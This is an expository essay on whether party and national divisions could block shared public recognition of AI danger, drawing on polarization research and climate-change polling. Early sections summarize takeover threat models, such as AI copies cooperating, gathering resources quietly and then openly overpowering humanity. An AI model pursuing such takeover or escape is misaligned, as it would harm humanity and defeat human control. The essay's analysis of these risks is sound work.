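# Whether party and national divisions would prevent a shared recognition of AI danger

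## What it would mean for AI danger to divide people by party or nation

AI danger is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence does catastrophic harm to humanity as a whole, including by escaping human control. Laws, treaties or a pause in development might reduce it, but each needs the consent of legislatures and governments, and so indirectly of many ordinary people. In the United States, such consent has become hard to get for some large risks. Democrats and Republicans, for example, came to disagree about climate change itself as well as about what to do. Some writers on AI fear that opinion about AI danger will split in the same way, by party within countries and by national interest between them.

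In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if they worked together to do so. Whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it. Karnofsky thinks humanity would have an advantage early on, because people could shut down the few places that housed most of the servers if everyone could see that the systems were trying to take over. But the scale of the threat might stay ambiguous while the systems gathered resources. He expects some warning signs but doubts that they would come early enough, since rebels in human civil wars also move quickly from quiet to open fighting once they see a chance of winning.

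The deadline may also fall well before any takeover. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people worried about AI can no longer do much to reduce the risk. One of Kokotajlo's three examples is a world where AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but public life has become so "politicized and tribal" that no government will take the risk seriously. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that people will probably recognize only in hindsight when AI became militarily or economically decisive.

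### The argument in five premises

Put together, the worry is an argument with five premises.

1. An effective response to AI danger needs shared recognition: enough of the actors whose consent the response requires must judge the same AI system, or kind of system, to be a danger to all of them.
2. People judge unfamiliar risks largely by what their own side says about them.
3. AI danger is becoming a party question, or will become one.
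4. It will become a question of national allegiance as well.
5. Division of this kind prevents recognition, or prevents action, in the time available.

If all five hold, humanity could fail to counter a threat that it had the means to counter. When a state fails in this way, scholars of international relations call it underbalancing. The argument needs only one of the two kinds of division. A treaty would still fail if the American parties agreed but the American and Chinese governments did not, and a hostile party in the US Senate could still block ratification even if the two governments agreed.

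The number of actors who must agree depends on the response. A government would not need consent from abroad to switch off a data center on its own soil, but a worldwide halt would need the consent of every country able to continue alone.

There is a formal case for the first premise. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between a movement split into *m* parts and an opponent split into *n* parts, where *s* is the opponent's total strength divided by the movement's. The parts meet in a chain of battles, and the larger the part, the better its odds. In the simplest version the movement's chance of winning the whole conflict is

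q = [1 − (sm/n)^m] / [1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)],

or m/(m+n) in the special case where sm = n. Let the opponent have ten parts and five times the movement's strength. A united movement then wins half the time, a movement in two parts wins 17% of the time, and one in three parts about 1%. Against an opponent of merely equal strength, by contrast, the united movement wins 90% of the time and the movement in two parts 96%, because in this model a side with more parts can lose more battles before it is beaten. Park and Tegmark prove the general point: once *s* is large enough, complete unity is the best arrangement, and the chance of winning shrinks towards zero as the parts multiply.

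Recognition matters in the model because members decide whether to unite based on how strong they believe the opponent is. A wider union forms only if all its members agree, and each loses something by joining. Someone who thinks the opponent's strength, *s*, is 1 when it is really 5 will refuse to unite two parts, believing that this lowers the odds from 96% to 90%, when it would actually raise them from 17% to 50%. This makes the premise precise but does not establish it for AI danger. Park and Tegmark were describing workers who lose their livelihoods and bargaining power to automation, and an opponent made up of the people promoting it. The parts in their model are also separate forces, whereas voters who disagree about a risk still live under one government, which can act without unanimity.

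Saunders gives a simple version of the third premise in *AIPolitics 19*, part of a commentary series on AI politics, predicting that AI will "activate familiar" divides rather than create new ones, and will sort into party politics as trade and immigration did. On the fourth premise, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project of the RAND research institute, describes two fears that either the United States or China might have if the other seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds people at thousands of tasks. One is that the rival would subjugate it. The other is of what superintelligence might do to humanity once loose, and only this fear gives the two governments a common enemy.

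### Politicization, polarization and dislike

Much confusion on this subject comes from terms with several meanings. *Understanding Polarization*, by Bramson, Grim and colleagues, lists nine distinct phenomena that scholars have called polarization, and "politicization" is used about as loosely.

A question becomes politicized when parties or governments contest it in public. If two party leaders publicly take opposite sides on a bill to license large AI systems, the question is politicized even if no voter has changed an opinion. Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020), in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, instead measure politicization by how prominently politicians figure in news about a subject, so leaders who unite against a common risk also politicize it. They call the process "not inherently negative" and are more concerned about coverage that also differs along party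 lines. Bolsen and Druckman, in *Competition over the Politicization of Science*, use the word more narrowly, for exploiting the uncertainty inherent in science to promote an agenda.

Partisan polarization is a wide difference in what supporters of different parties believe about a question. If nearly all Democrats thought that an AI system might escape control and nearly all Republicans thought the idea absurd, opinion would be polarized, even if no politician had ever mentioned it. The party gap is the difference between the percentages of each party's supporters who give a particular answer to a poll question. If 70% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes, the gap is 25 percentage points. A party gap of three or four points is too small to count as polarization.

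Identity-coding happens when a belief about a fact comes to signal which group a person belongs to. For example, a man who worries about AI might keep quiet at a family barbecue because his relatives would take the worry as a sign that he had begun voting for the other party. But groups can also disagree without identity-coding. Farmers and city people may differ about how bad a drought is because farmers look at the fields every day, and neither group would consider a member disloyal for giving the other answer. A gap between groups therefore does not show on its own whether identity-coding has taken place.

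Affective polarization, or dislike of the other party, is about people rather than issues. Two neighbors may agree that AI is dangerous, and even on what to do about it, but still not want their children to marry each other because one family votes Democratic and the other Republican. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard measure. Survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the score for the other party from the score for their own. The difference grew from about 23 points in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because respondents rated the other party lower. Iyengar and colleagues argue that this dislike is distinct from disagreement on issues and can grow while disagreement shrinks.

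An experiment also supports the separation between party hostility and views on an issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans' hostility across party lines eased after political conversations with an AI chatbot that broke their expectations, such as one from the other side that agreed with them. Their attitudes on the issue became neither stronger nor more moderate. The parties could therefore loathe each other and still both fear AI, though that would not mean they could pass a law together.

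### Four things on which people can divide

People can disagree about whether AI is dangerous, what the danger is, which remedy is right, and whom to trust to apply it. Those who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about the other three.

People can disagree about whether the danger is real without disagreeing about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, 82% of the 9,182 pairings of an optimistic with a pessimistic conclusion were direct contradictions, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs. The two sides rarely differed over present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both treat human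 extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can in principle settle such questions, though some of it may arrive only when a catastrophe happens. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and voters who take the same positions may do so for different reasons.

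Suppose 80% of each of two parties' supporters tell a pollster that AI threatens the country. One party's supporters fear a system that escapes control, and the other's fear that a foreign rival will build the system first. The party gap is zero, but there is no shared recognition of danger, because the first fear is a reason to slow down and the second is a reason to hurry. A poll question about "danger" alone would not reveal this difference.

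Conversely, people with different fears sometimes want the same thing. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) recounts how supporters first warned of racial bias in the software, and how an opponent denied that any existed. The Republican sponsor then shifted to the complaint that nobody could see inside the "black box". Legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias but kept the public's right to inspect them, and the bill passed unanimously. This counts against the first premise of the worry, because the legislature acted together without agreeing on what the problem was. *Keep the Coalition Large*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly seeks support for a ban on superintelligence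 from people who disagree about AI art, drone warfare and self-driving cars, although it does ask them to share the one fear that matters for the ban.

The parties can also agree on the danger but reject each other's remedies. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans picked the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of the Democrats wanted formal government regulation, against 38% of the Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. The parties differed by about 31 points on building up the government's own expertise in AI. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and the survey mostly concerned narrower harms such as bias and loss of privacy, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A similar pattern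 appears in actual votes. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a block of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild measures was partly a "pseudo-consensus", which lasts until somebody proposes something stronger. Such agreement may therefore not extend to the most discussed remedies for AI danger, such as a pause, which are much stronger than requiring a notice to job applicants.

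The parties could agree on everything else and still be divided over whom to trust. In the same survey, Republicans gave private companies much more weight as advisers than Democrats did, while Democrats leaned more towards international bodies and the federal government. Both parties were about equally willing to hear academics on specific questions. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side, civil rights and consumer groups on the other, and no academic witnesses. The next year, six academics testified for a stricter bill on facial recognition, which won more Republican votes. Their testimony may have helped, but the later bill also restrained police and schools and left private insurers alone. Scientists cannot be counted on to keep the trust of both parties, either. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science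 and Technology, describes trust in science as a new political divide among Americans.

Party or national divisions prevent shared recognition of AI danger when people disagree about whether there is a danger, or which one. People who agree on the danger can still be kept from acting by disagreements about remedies and trust, which more persuasive evidence of the danger would do little to resolve.

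### Two societies with the same average

Even on a single, well-worded question, the national average can mislead. In two imaginary societies, Arden and Breck, each split evenly between two parties, a pollster asks everyone whether a certain kind of AI system is a danger to all.

| | Party A: yes | Party B: yes | Average | Party gap | Majority in both parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 62% | 58% | 60% | 4 points | Yes |
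| Breck | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points | No |

A newspaper would report the same 60% in both places. In Arden, a politician of either party who votes for a restraint has the backing of most of that party's supporters. In Breck, a party B politician who votes for one goes against the views of 70% of party B's supporters. A law that needs votes from both parties can therefore probably pass in Arden but probably not in Breck.

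Breck is not always worse off than Arden. If party A can govern alone, its near-unanimous supporters may push it to act sooner and more forcefully than either party in Arden would, although the restraint may last only until party B wins an election. Arden's agreement is also fragile. If support fell by nine points in each party, it would be 53% in party A and 49% in party B, no longer a majority in both.

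The party gap is therefore a poor measure of shared recognition by itself. If 95% of one party and 55% of the other recognize the danger, the gap is 40 points even though majorities of both recognize it. There is no gap if only 20% of each party recognizes the danger. Where both parties must consent, the lower of the two shares is more informative than the gap.

If Arden and Breck are instead pairs of countries, and each country can build the system on its own, the average becomes meaningless, because voters in a country where 90% see the danger can't outvote those in a country where 30% do.

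## How a new risk becomes a sign of group loyalty

Hardly any voter can check whether an AI system is likely to escape human control, so most have to take somebody's word for it. The second premise of the worry is that they will take the word of their own side. People often do this with unfamiliar subjects, but it is less clear why. The reason matters because people who merely trust the wrong sources can be corrected by another source they trust, while people protecting their place in a group may not want to be corrected.

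### Following party leaders

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of elite cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). An elite cue is a public signal from a politician, commentator or other leading figure that shows followers which view goes with their side. In Zaller's model, people who follow politics more closely are more likely to receive a message, which they then accept or reject. Rejecting it on partisan grounds takes some political knowledge, because people must realize that it comes from the other party. When a pollster asks for an opinion, most people don't have one ready, so they form one from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

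The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it. To use invented numbers, someone who ignores politics might have a 20% chance of hearing a warning about AI from the other party's politicians and, with no idea who is behind it, an 80% chance of accepting it, which makes 16% overall. For someone who follows the news now and then, the chances might be 60% and 50%, or 30% overall. A political enthusiast might have a 95% chance of hearing the warning but only a 10% chance of accepting it, because it comes from the other side. That makes under 10% overall, so the people in the middle are the most likely to be persuaded.

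Zaller's model also predicts when a public will split. If the leaders of both parties send the same message, attentive people in both parties will believe it more than inattentive people do. If the leaders disagree, the most attentive partisans will end up furthest apart. In Zaller's main example, the Vietnam War, attentive liberals supported the war more than inattentive ones did in the mid-1960s, when most leading politicians backed it. By 1970 prominent liberals had turned against it, and so had attentive liberals. On this account, supporters of the two parties may hold similar views only because their leaders have not disagreed yet.

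James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested how party cues compete with arguments in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). They asked Americans about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Participants read arguments for and against each, some strong and some weak. The researchers told some participants nothing about where the parties stood. They told others which party favored which side, and that the parties were either close together, with members on both sides, or far apart and united.

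That detail changed how people decided. Participants who believed the parties were close together sided with the stronger argument when one was clearly stronger. Those who believed the parties were far apart followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument. They also rated their party's argument as the better one and felt more confident in their opinions. The individual comparisons are rough, however, because participants were split across 26 experimental conditions, the smallest with 44 people (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026, *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*).

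In the 2013 experiment, arguments outweighed party positions whenever the parties seemed close. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, therefore goes too far when it draws on work by Druckman and Slothuus to argue that the public "falls into the lines ordered by their political champions". Arguments may keep some of their force even when leaders oppose them. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed several thousand Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, along with the positions of Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument worked about as well on people who had just learned that their own leader disagreed with it. Someone whose party leader calls AI danger a fantasy might therefore start out less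 concerned and still respond to evidence.

News that the public is divided affects people differently from news that leaders are divided. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) finds that people who read about a deeply divided public react against the division by moderating their own positions, but also come to dislike the other party more. A headline saying that AI divides America might therefore do less harm to shared recognition of the danger than a senator's speech, but it could still increase dislike between people who have to cooperate.

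### Fitting beliefs to the group

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks that people can divide over a risk without any leader telling them to. In his theory of cultural cognition, people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of their group. For example, a rancher who is wrong about whether climate change is dangerous suffers little for her mistake, because her own vote and truck make no measurable difference to the climate. But if she gives an answer that her neighbors despise, she may lose friends and customers. She is better off believing what they believe, and Kahan thinks she comes to do so without consciously calculating it. When millions of people do this, the country may fail to recognize a danger that threatens all of them. The same reasoning applies to AI, since no single voter's opinion decides whether a company builds a dangerous system.

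Kahan groups people by their values rather than by party, using questionnaires that place them on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Individualists tend to dismiss the risks of technology, because taking them seriously would justify restraints on markets. Hierarchical people tend to hear warnings about these risks as attacks on those in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians are more willing to believe the warnings, because they already see industry as a source of inequality or selfishness.

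If this is right, information alone could divide people who had not disagreed before. Braman, Kahan and colleagues tested this with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), later published in Nature Nanotechnology as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). In December 2006, they surveyed 1,862 American adults, over 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 participants read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible harms, such as toxic particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a four-point scale, with higher numbers more favorable to nanotechnology.

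| | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The average hardly changed because the groups moved in opposite directions. After reading both paragraphs, hierarchical individualists became more favorable and egalitarian communitarians became less favorable. Liberals began slightly more favorable than conservatives (2.78 against 2.66) and ended slightly less favorable (2.62 against 2.71).

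The shifts were small, though. The final gap between the two cultural groups was 0.24, or 8% of the length of the scale, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a small difference to reach statistical significance. The gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from zero to 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that balanced information can divide people by worldview, but weak evidence that it divides them by party.

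The study also suggests that polls about new technologies are easy to misread. Among participants who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought that its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. Braman and colleagues concluded that an individualist outlook made people both less worried and more curious about technology. Commentators had taken such figures to mean that people would worry less as they learned more, but learning about nanotechnology can't explain why those familiar with it were also less worried about mad cow disease, private guns and gay marriage. By the same logic, a poll in which heavy users of AI fear it less than other people do would not prove that using AI makes people less afraid of it.

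Education may not help either. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan and colleagues tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and arithmetic and asked how serious a risk climate change posed. Overall, concern fell very slightly as scores rose, though it should have risen if public doubt came from ignorance. Higher scorers were more worried among egalitarian communitarians but less worried among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups disagreed most at the highest scores. Kahan argues that people who reason well are better at defending what their group believes. But a survey can't establish that this is the cause, and Zaller's model explains the same pattern without assuming that people work to defend their group's beliefs. People who know more science probably also follow more politics, and so have heard more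 of what their own side's leaders say about the climate.

### Disliking the remedy

Jacobson and colleagues found that American state legislators mostly agreed that AI's risks were a major concern but split over regulation. That split may weaken their agreement about the risks. Campbell and Kay (2014) argue in *Solution Aversion* that people who dislike the remedy proposed for a problem come to doubt the problem itself.

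Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some read that the remedy was a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, and others that it was green technology from the free market. Of the Republicans who read about regulation, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The choice of remedy made no difference among Democrats. But when the proposed remedy for violent burglaries was looser gun laws, liberals who favored gun control similarly played down how often those burglaries happen.

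Solution aversion need not involve a group. Campbell told VICE News that the effect was "about ideology not about party membership". The rancher in Kahan's theory believes what her neighbors believe, but a libertarian with no neighbors could still doubt a danger because the remedy was a new federal agency. A respected friend might persuade people who doubt AI danger because their friends do, while a different remedy might do more to persuade those who have only ever heard the danger mentioned together with a government-ordered pause and doubt it for that reason.

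The size of the effect is uncertain. The three experiments that Duke describes had between 120 and 188 participants each, from both parties. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, 30 for each remedy, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way. Much larger studies of climate messages have found much smaller effects. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects also varied little between the parties, contrary to theories that people respond best to messages aimed at their own side. Campbell and Kay were members of the megastudy team. The megastudy does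 not refute solution aversion, because changing the wording of a message is different from changing the proposed remedy. But it is a reason to doubt that offering skeptics a remedy they like better would more than double the share who accept a danger, as it did in the smaller experiment.

### Nanotechnology outside the laboratory

The Yale researchers worried that nanotechnology, like nuclear power, would become a lasting source of dispute between people with different values. In analytica-world's *Nanotechnology 'culture war' possible, says Yale study*, Kahan said there was "still plenty of time" to find ways of explaining the risks to all of these people, and that the only mistake would be to assume such efforts were unnecessary.

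No political quarrel over nanotechnology developed. Congress had voted money for research in 2003 with support from both parties, manufacturers went on putting nanomaterials into sunscreens and clothing, and neither party made nanotechnology a signature issue. Each theory can explain this in hindsight. Zaller would point out that no prominent politician told followers what to think about it. On Kahan's account, people never risked losing friends over their views on nanoparticles. Campbell and Kay could add that nobody was demanding a remedy expensive enough for people to resent. One case can't show which of these missing conditions mattered most.

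The nanotechnology case shows that a division in the laboratory is a poor predictor of a division in politics. Participants split by worldview after a researcher gave them two paragraphs to read, but for years afterward hardly anyone gave the public a reason to split. Nothing about nanotechnology prevented it from being politicized. In a later experiment by Toby Bolsen and Druckman, which Pate and colleagues summarize, information that politicized the science of carbon nanotubes lowered support for them.

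### Bias, or trust in different people

People who want only the truth must still decide whom to believe, and if they trust different sources, they will draw different conclusions from the same warning. Psychologists distinguish such reasoning, which aims at accuracy, from directional reasoning, which aims at a conclusion one wants to reach. Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that researchers cannot tell the two apart in most studies. The findings above therefore don't prove that people care more about their side than about the truth.

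Suppose that Ruth and Carl each see a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that an AI system is a danger to everyone. Then the head of an AI company warns that it is. Ruth thinks such a person is four times as likely to give this warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. Carl thinks the warning is half as likely if the danger is real, because he suspects that companies boast about the power of their products to impress investors, and that a company that had really built something dangerous would keep quiet. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, Ruth multiplies her odds by 4 and Carl multiplies his by one half.

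Ruth's odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Carl's become 0.5 to 9, which is 1/19, or about 5%. After three independent warnings of this kind, Ruth's odds are 64 to 9 and Carl's are 1 to 72, so Ruth is at about 88% and Carl at about 1%. They started in perfect agreement, heard the same words and made no mistake in their reasoning, and they are now 86 points apart. (The word "independent" is essential here. If the second and third speakers were only repeating the first, Ruth and Carl should both have stopped after one revision.)

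Experiments do not automatically avoid this problem. *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), by Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand, examines a common design in which researchers randomly show participants evidence that either suits or challenges their politics. Participants usually judge the agreeable evidence more favourably. But this may not be due to political motivation, because evidence that suits people's politics also tends to fit what they already believed, and it is reasonable to look harder at a surprising result.

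The objection also applies to the other experiments. The egalitarians in the nanotechnology study may have started with a lower opinion of industry's safety record, which would have given them a reason to put more weight on the paragraph about harms. In Campbell and Kay's experiment, a Republican who saw a climate forecast paired with a carbon tax could have guessed that the forecast came from people who already wanted the tax, and discounted it.

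One experiment seemed to show bias more directly, because its question had a right answer. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 Americans. Some saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, but many people see the large 223 and conclude that the cream works. Participants who were good with numbers got this right more often. Others saw the same figures presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that version, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most among the highly numerate.

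The finding that numerate people are more prone to politically biased reasoning has not held up well. If it had, the people best able to follow the technical evidence on AI danger would also have been the best at explaining it away. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not confirm the original result. A 2023 paper by Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, *No Association between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*, found no link either. People may still reason with a bias towards their own side, but there is now little reason to think that the numerate do it more than others.

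A cleaner test changes people's motives but gives everyone the same information. Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook did this in 2014 with a summary of a 2007 American energy law. As Pate and colleagues recount, participants who learned that they would have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group did. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy, and their answers did not differ from the control group's. So party loyalty can change what people conclude from the same facts. But people who weren't reminded of their loyalties may already reason much like people trying to be accurate, or the accuracy prompt may have been too weak to have any effect.

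Self-interest is another possible motive for denying a risk, but the evidence that it biases people's beliefs is poor. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,000 American adults. Some were given a selfish reason to doubt that humans cause climate change, because they could keep money instead of donating it to fight the problem. The researchers expected these people to talk themselves into doubt, but found no evidence that they did. A few dollars are a weaker motive than the respect of one's friends, so the result doesn't bear directly on Kahan's theory. It does suggest that people are somewhat less free to believe what suits them than writers on denial sometimes assume.

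In the experiment reported in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, telling people what scientists believed about climate change briefly changed their own beliefs but did not increase their support for action. Participants who were skeptical of the information rated scientists as less certain about climate change than the control group did. The paper lists strong prior beliefs and partisan bias among several explanations that fit these results, but the experiment does not show which is right.

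The dispute matters because it affects how Carl would respond to a new warning. Suppose he is honest, and an engineer he trusts tells him that the system is dangerous. If he thinks the engineer is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, one warning raises his estimate from about 1% back to 5%, and three independent warnings from people like the engineer raise it to 47%. If he is instead protecting his standing among friends who laugh at the whole idea, he will decide that the engineer has sold out. Most people are probably some mixture of the two. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that people ignore evidence their own side rejects. It is more defensible as a claim that people start with different beliefs and trust different people, which may be enough to divide them for longer than the time available to respond to AI.

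### Which of these conditions AI danger meets

There is less direct evidence about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether respondents thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate and whether they meant to vote for the left or the right. Politics was more central to the beliefs of people who saw AI as a risk than to the beliefs of those who saw it as an opportunity. But the statistical model assumed that political leaning could influence views on AI and never the reverse, so it could not have detected people who chose a party for its position on technology. A survey of this kind also cannot separate party loyalty from values that lead a person both to that party and to a view of AI.

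To find out whether party cues move opinion on AI danger, researchers have to assign the cues at random. They could give every participant the same warning, attributed to a Democratic senator for half of them and a Republican senator for the rest. They should also ask how much participants trust the speaker and what they believed beforehand, or the result will be open to Druckman and McGrath's objection. Running the experiment on language models playing voters would be cheaper but unreliable. When Pate and colleagues ran four older studies of this kind on ten models, no model's answers closely tracked those of the human participants.

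Until then, the best guide is how closely AI danger resembles the risks that have divided people before. A risk is more likely to become a sign of group loyalty when people can't see the evidence for themselves. An office worker can notice when software takes over a colleague's job. But the public learns about the danger of an AI system escaping human control mostly from test results, company reports and arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. A person can believe in that danger or dismiss it for years without daily life proving them wrong.

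People must then rely on experts, which is a bigger problem for AI danger than for climate change. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that, of the messages in the climate megastudy, those about the scientific consensus did the most to change people's belief that the world had warmed. No message could honestly claim such a consensus about AI, because prominent researchers disagree on whether the danger is real. Many of those who know the systems best also work for the companies that sell them, which makes Carl's suspicion easy to hold.

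A pause or a strict licensing law for AI would also hurt investors and companies, and would offend anyone who dislikes government control of business or fears falling behind a foreign rival. Assessing the risks of nanotechnology also depended on indirect evidence and expert judgment, but nobody seriously proposed to halt it. In this respect AI danger is closer to climate change. Solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes its remedies, could therefore arise even before a party leader takes a position.

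The theories make different predictions, however. If Kahan is right, hierarchical individualists should already be dismissing AI danger and egalitarian communitarians accepting it, as they do with other risks from industry. This should create some gap between the parties, because conservatives tend towards the first outlook and liberals towards the second. Under Zaller's model, supporters of both parties can be equally worried as long as their leaders send no clear signal. Once the leaders do, attentive voters should be the first to divide along party lines.

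## Why climate change and COVID-19 split the parties and the ozone layer did not

Pollsters were asking Americans about climate change before the parties disagreed about it, so the growth of the division is unusually well documented. Since 1989 Gallup has asked people how much they personally worry about various environmental problems. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared the answers from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In 1990 Democrats, Republicans and independents had similar levels of worry about all six problems she compared, including global warming. Guber also combined the six answers into a worry score from 0 to 18 and controlled for age, education, income, race and sex. The predicted score for a liberal Democrat was higher than for a conservative Republican by 1 point in 1990, about 2 in 2000 and about 4.5 in 2010.

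Another Gallup question asks whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In the table below, the figures for 1998 and 2008 come from Guber. Those for 2001 and 2010 come from McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| "Already begun" | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
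|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Republicans became more doubtful, but Democrats moved further in the other direction. The rise among Democrats accounts for 36 of the 55 points by which the gap widened, and the fall among Republicans accounts for 19. The Republican figure has hardly changed since 2010. Some of this may be people changing parties rather than changing their minds. Republicans moved more than Democrats on the cause of warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity. The figures are now 90% and 28%.

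The partisan split on climate change has also lasted. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports a 54-point gap between the parties on human causes, and the gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. About four in ten Republicans under 30 now think that humans are the main cause, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. The gap may therefore shrink as younger Republicans replace older ones, but that would take decades.

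### How the parties came apart over climate

Party leaders disagreed about the environment long before their voters did. Guber notes that congressional votes on the environment had always split along party lines, while researchers in the 1970s and 1980s kept finding that party made little difference to public opinion. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (American Institute of Physics, 2025) traces the leaders' disagreement to the 1960s and 1970s, when environmentalism became associated with the New Left and conservatives built think tanks to fight all kinds of regulation. In a 1983 report, the Environmental Protection Agency warned that warming could be catastrophic. Officials in Ronald Reagan's administration called the report alarmist and pointed to a calmer one from the National Academy of Sciences.

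The parties agreed on climate change at first. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised in the 1988 campaign to do something about the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate approved with little dispute. The convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them, but only for rich countries. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, so both parties initially opposed such a treaty.

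The public began to divide that autumn. In October, President Bill Clinton held a White House conference on climate. He and Vice President Al Gore argued for action, and many prominent Republicans expressed doubt. In *American Opinion on Global Warming*, published in Resources, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues report telephone surveys of 688 adults just before this debate and 725 just after it. The share who believed that the world had been warming hardly changed, from 77% to 79%. But it rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 17 in about three months. Each survey probably included only a hundred or so strong supporters of each party, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap also widened on the other three questions for which the article gives party figures.

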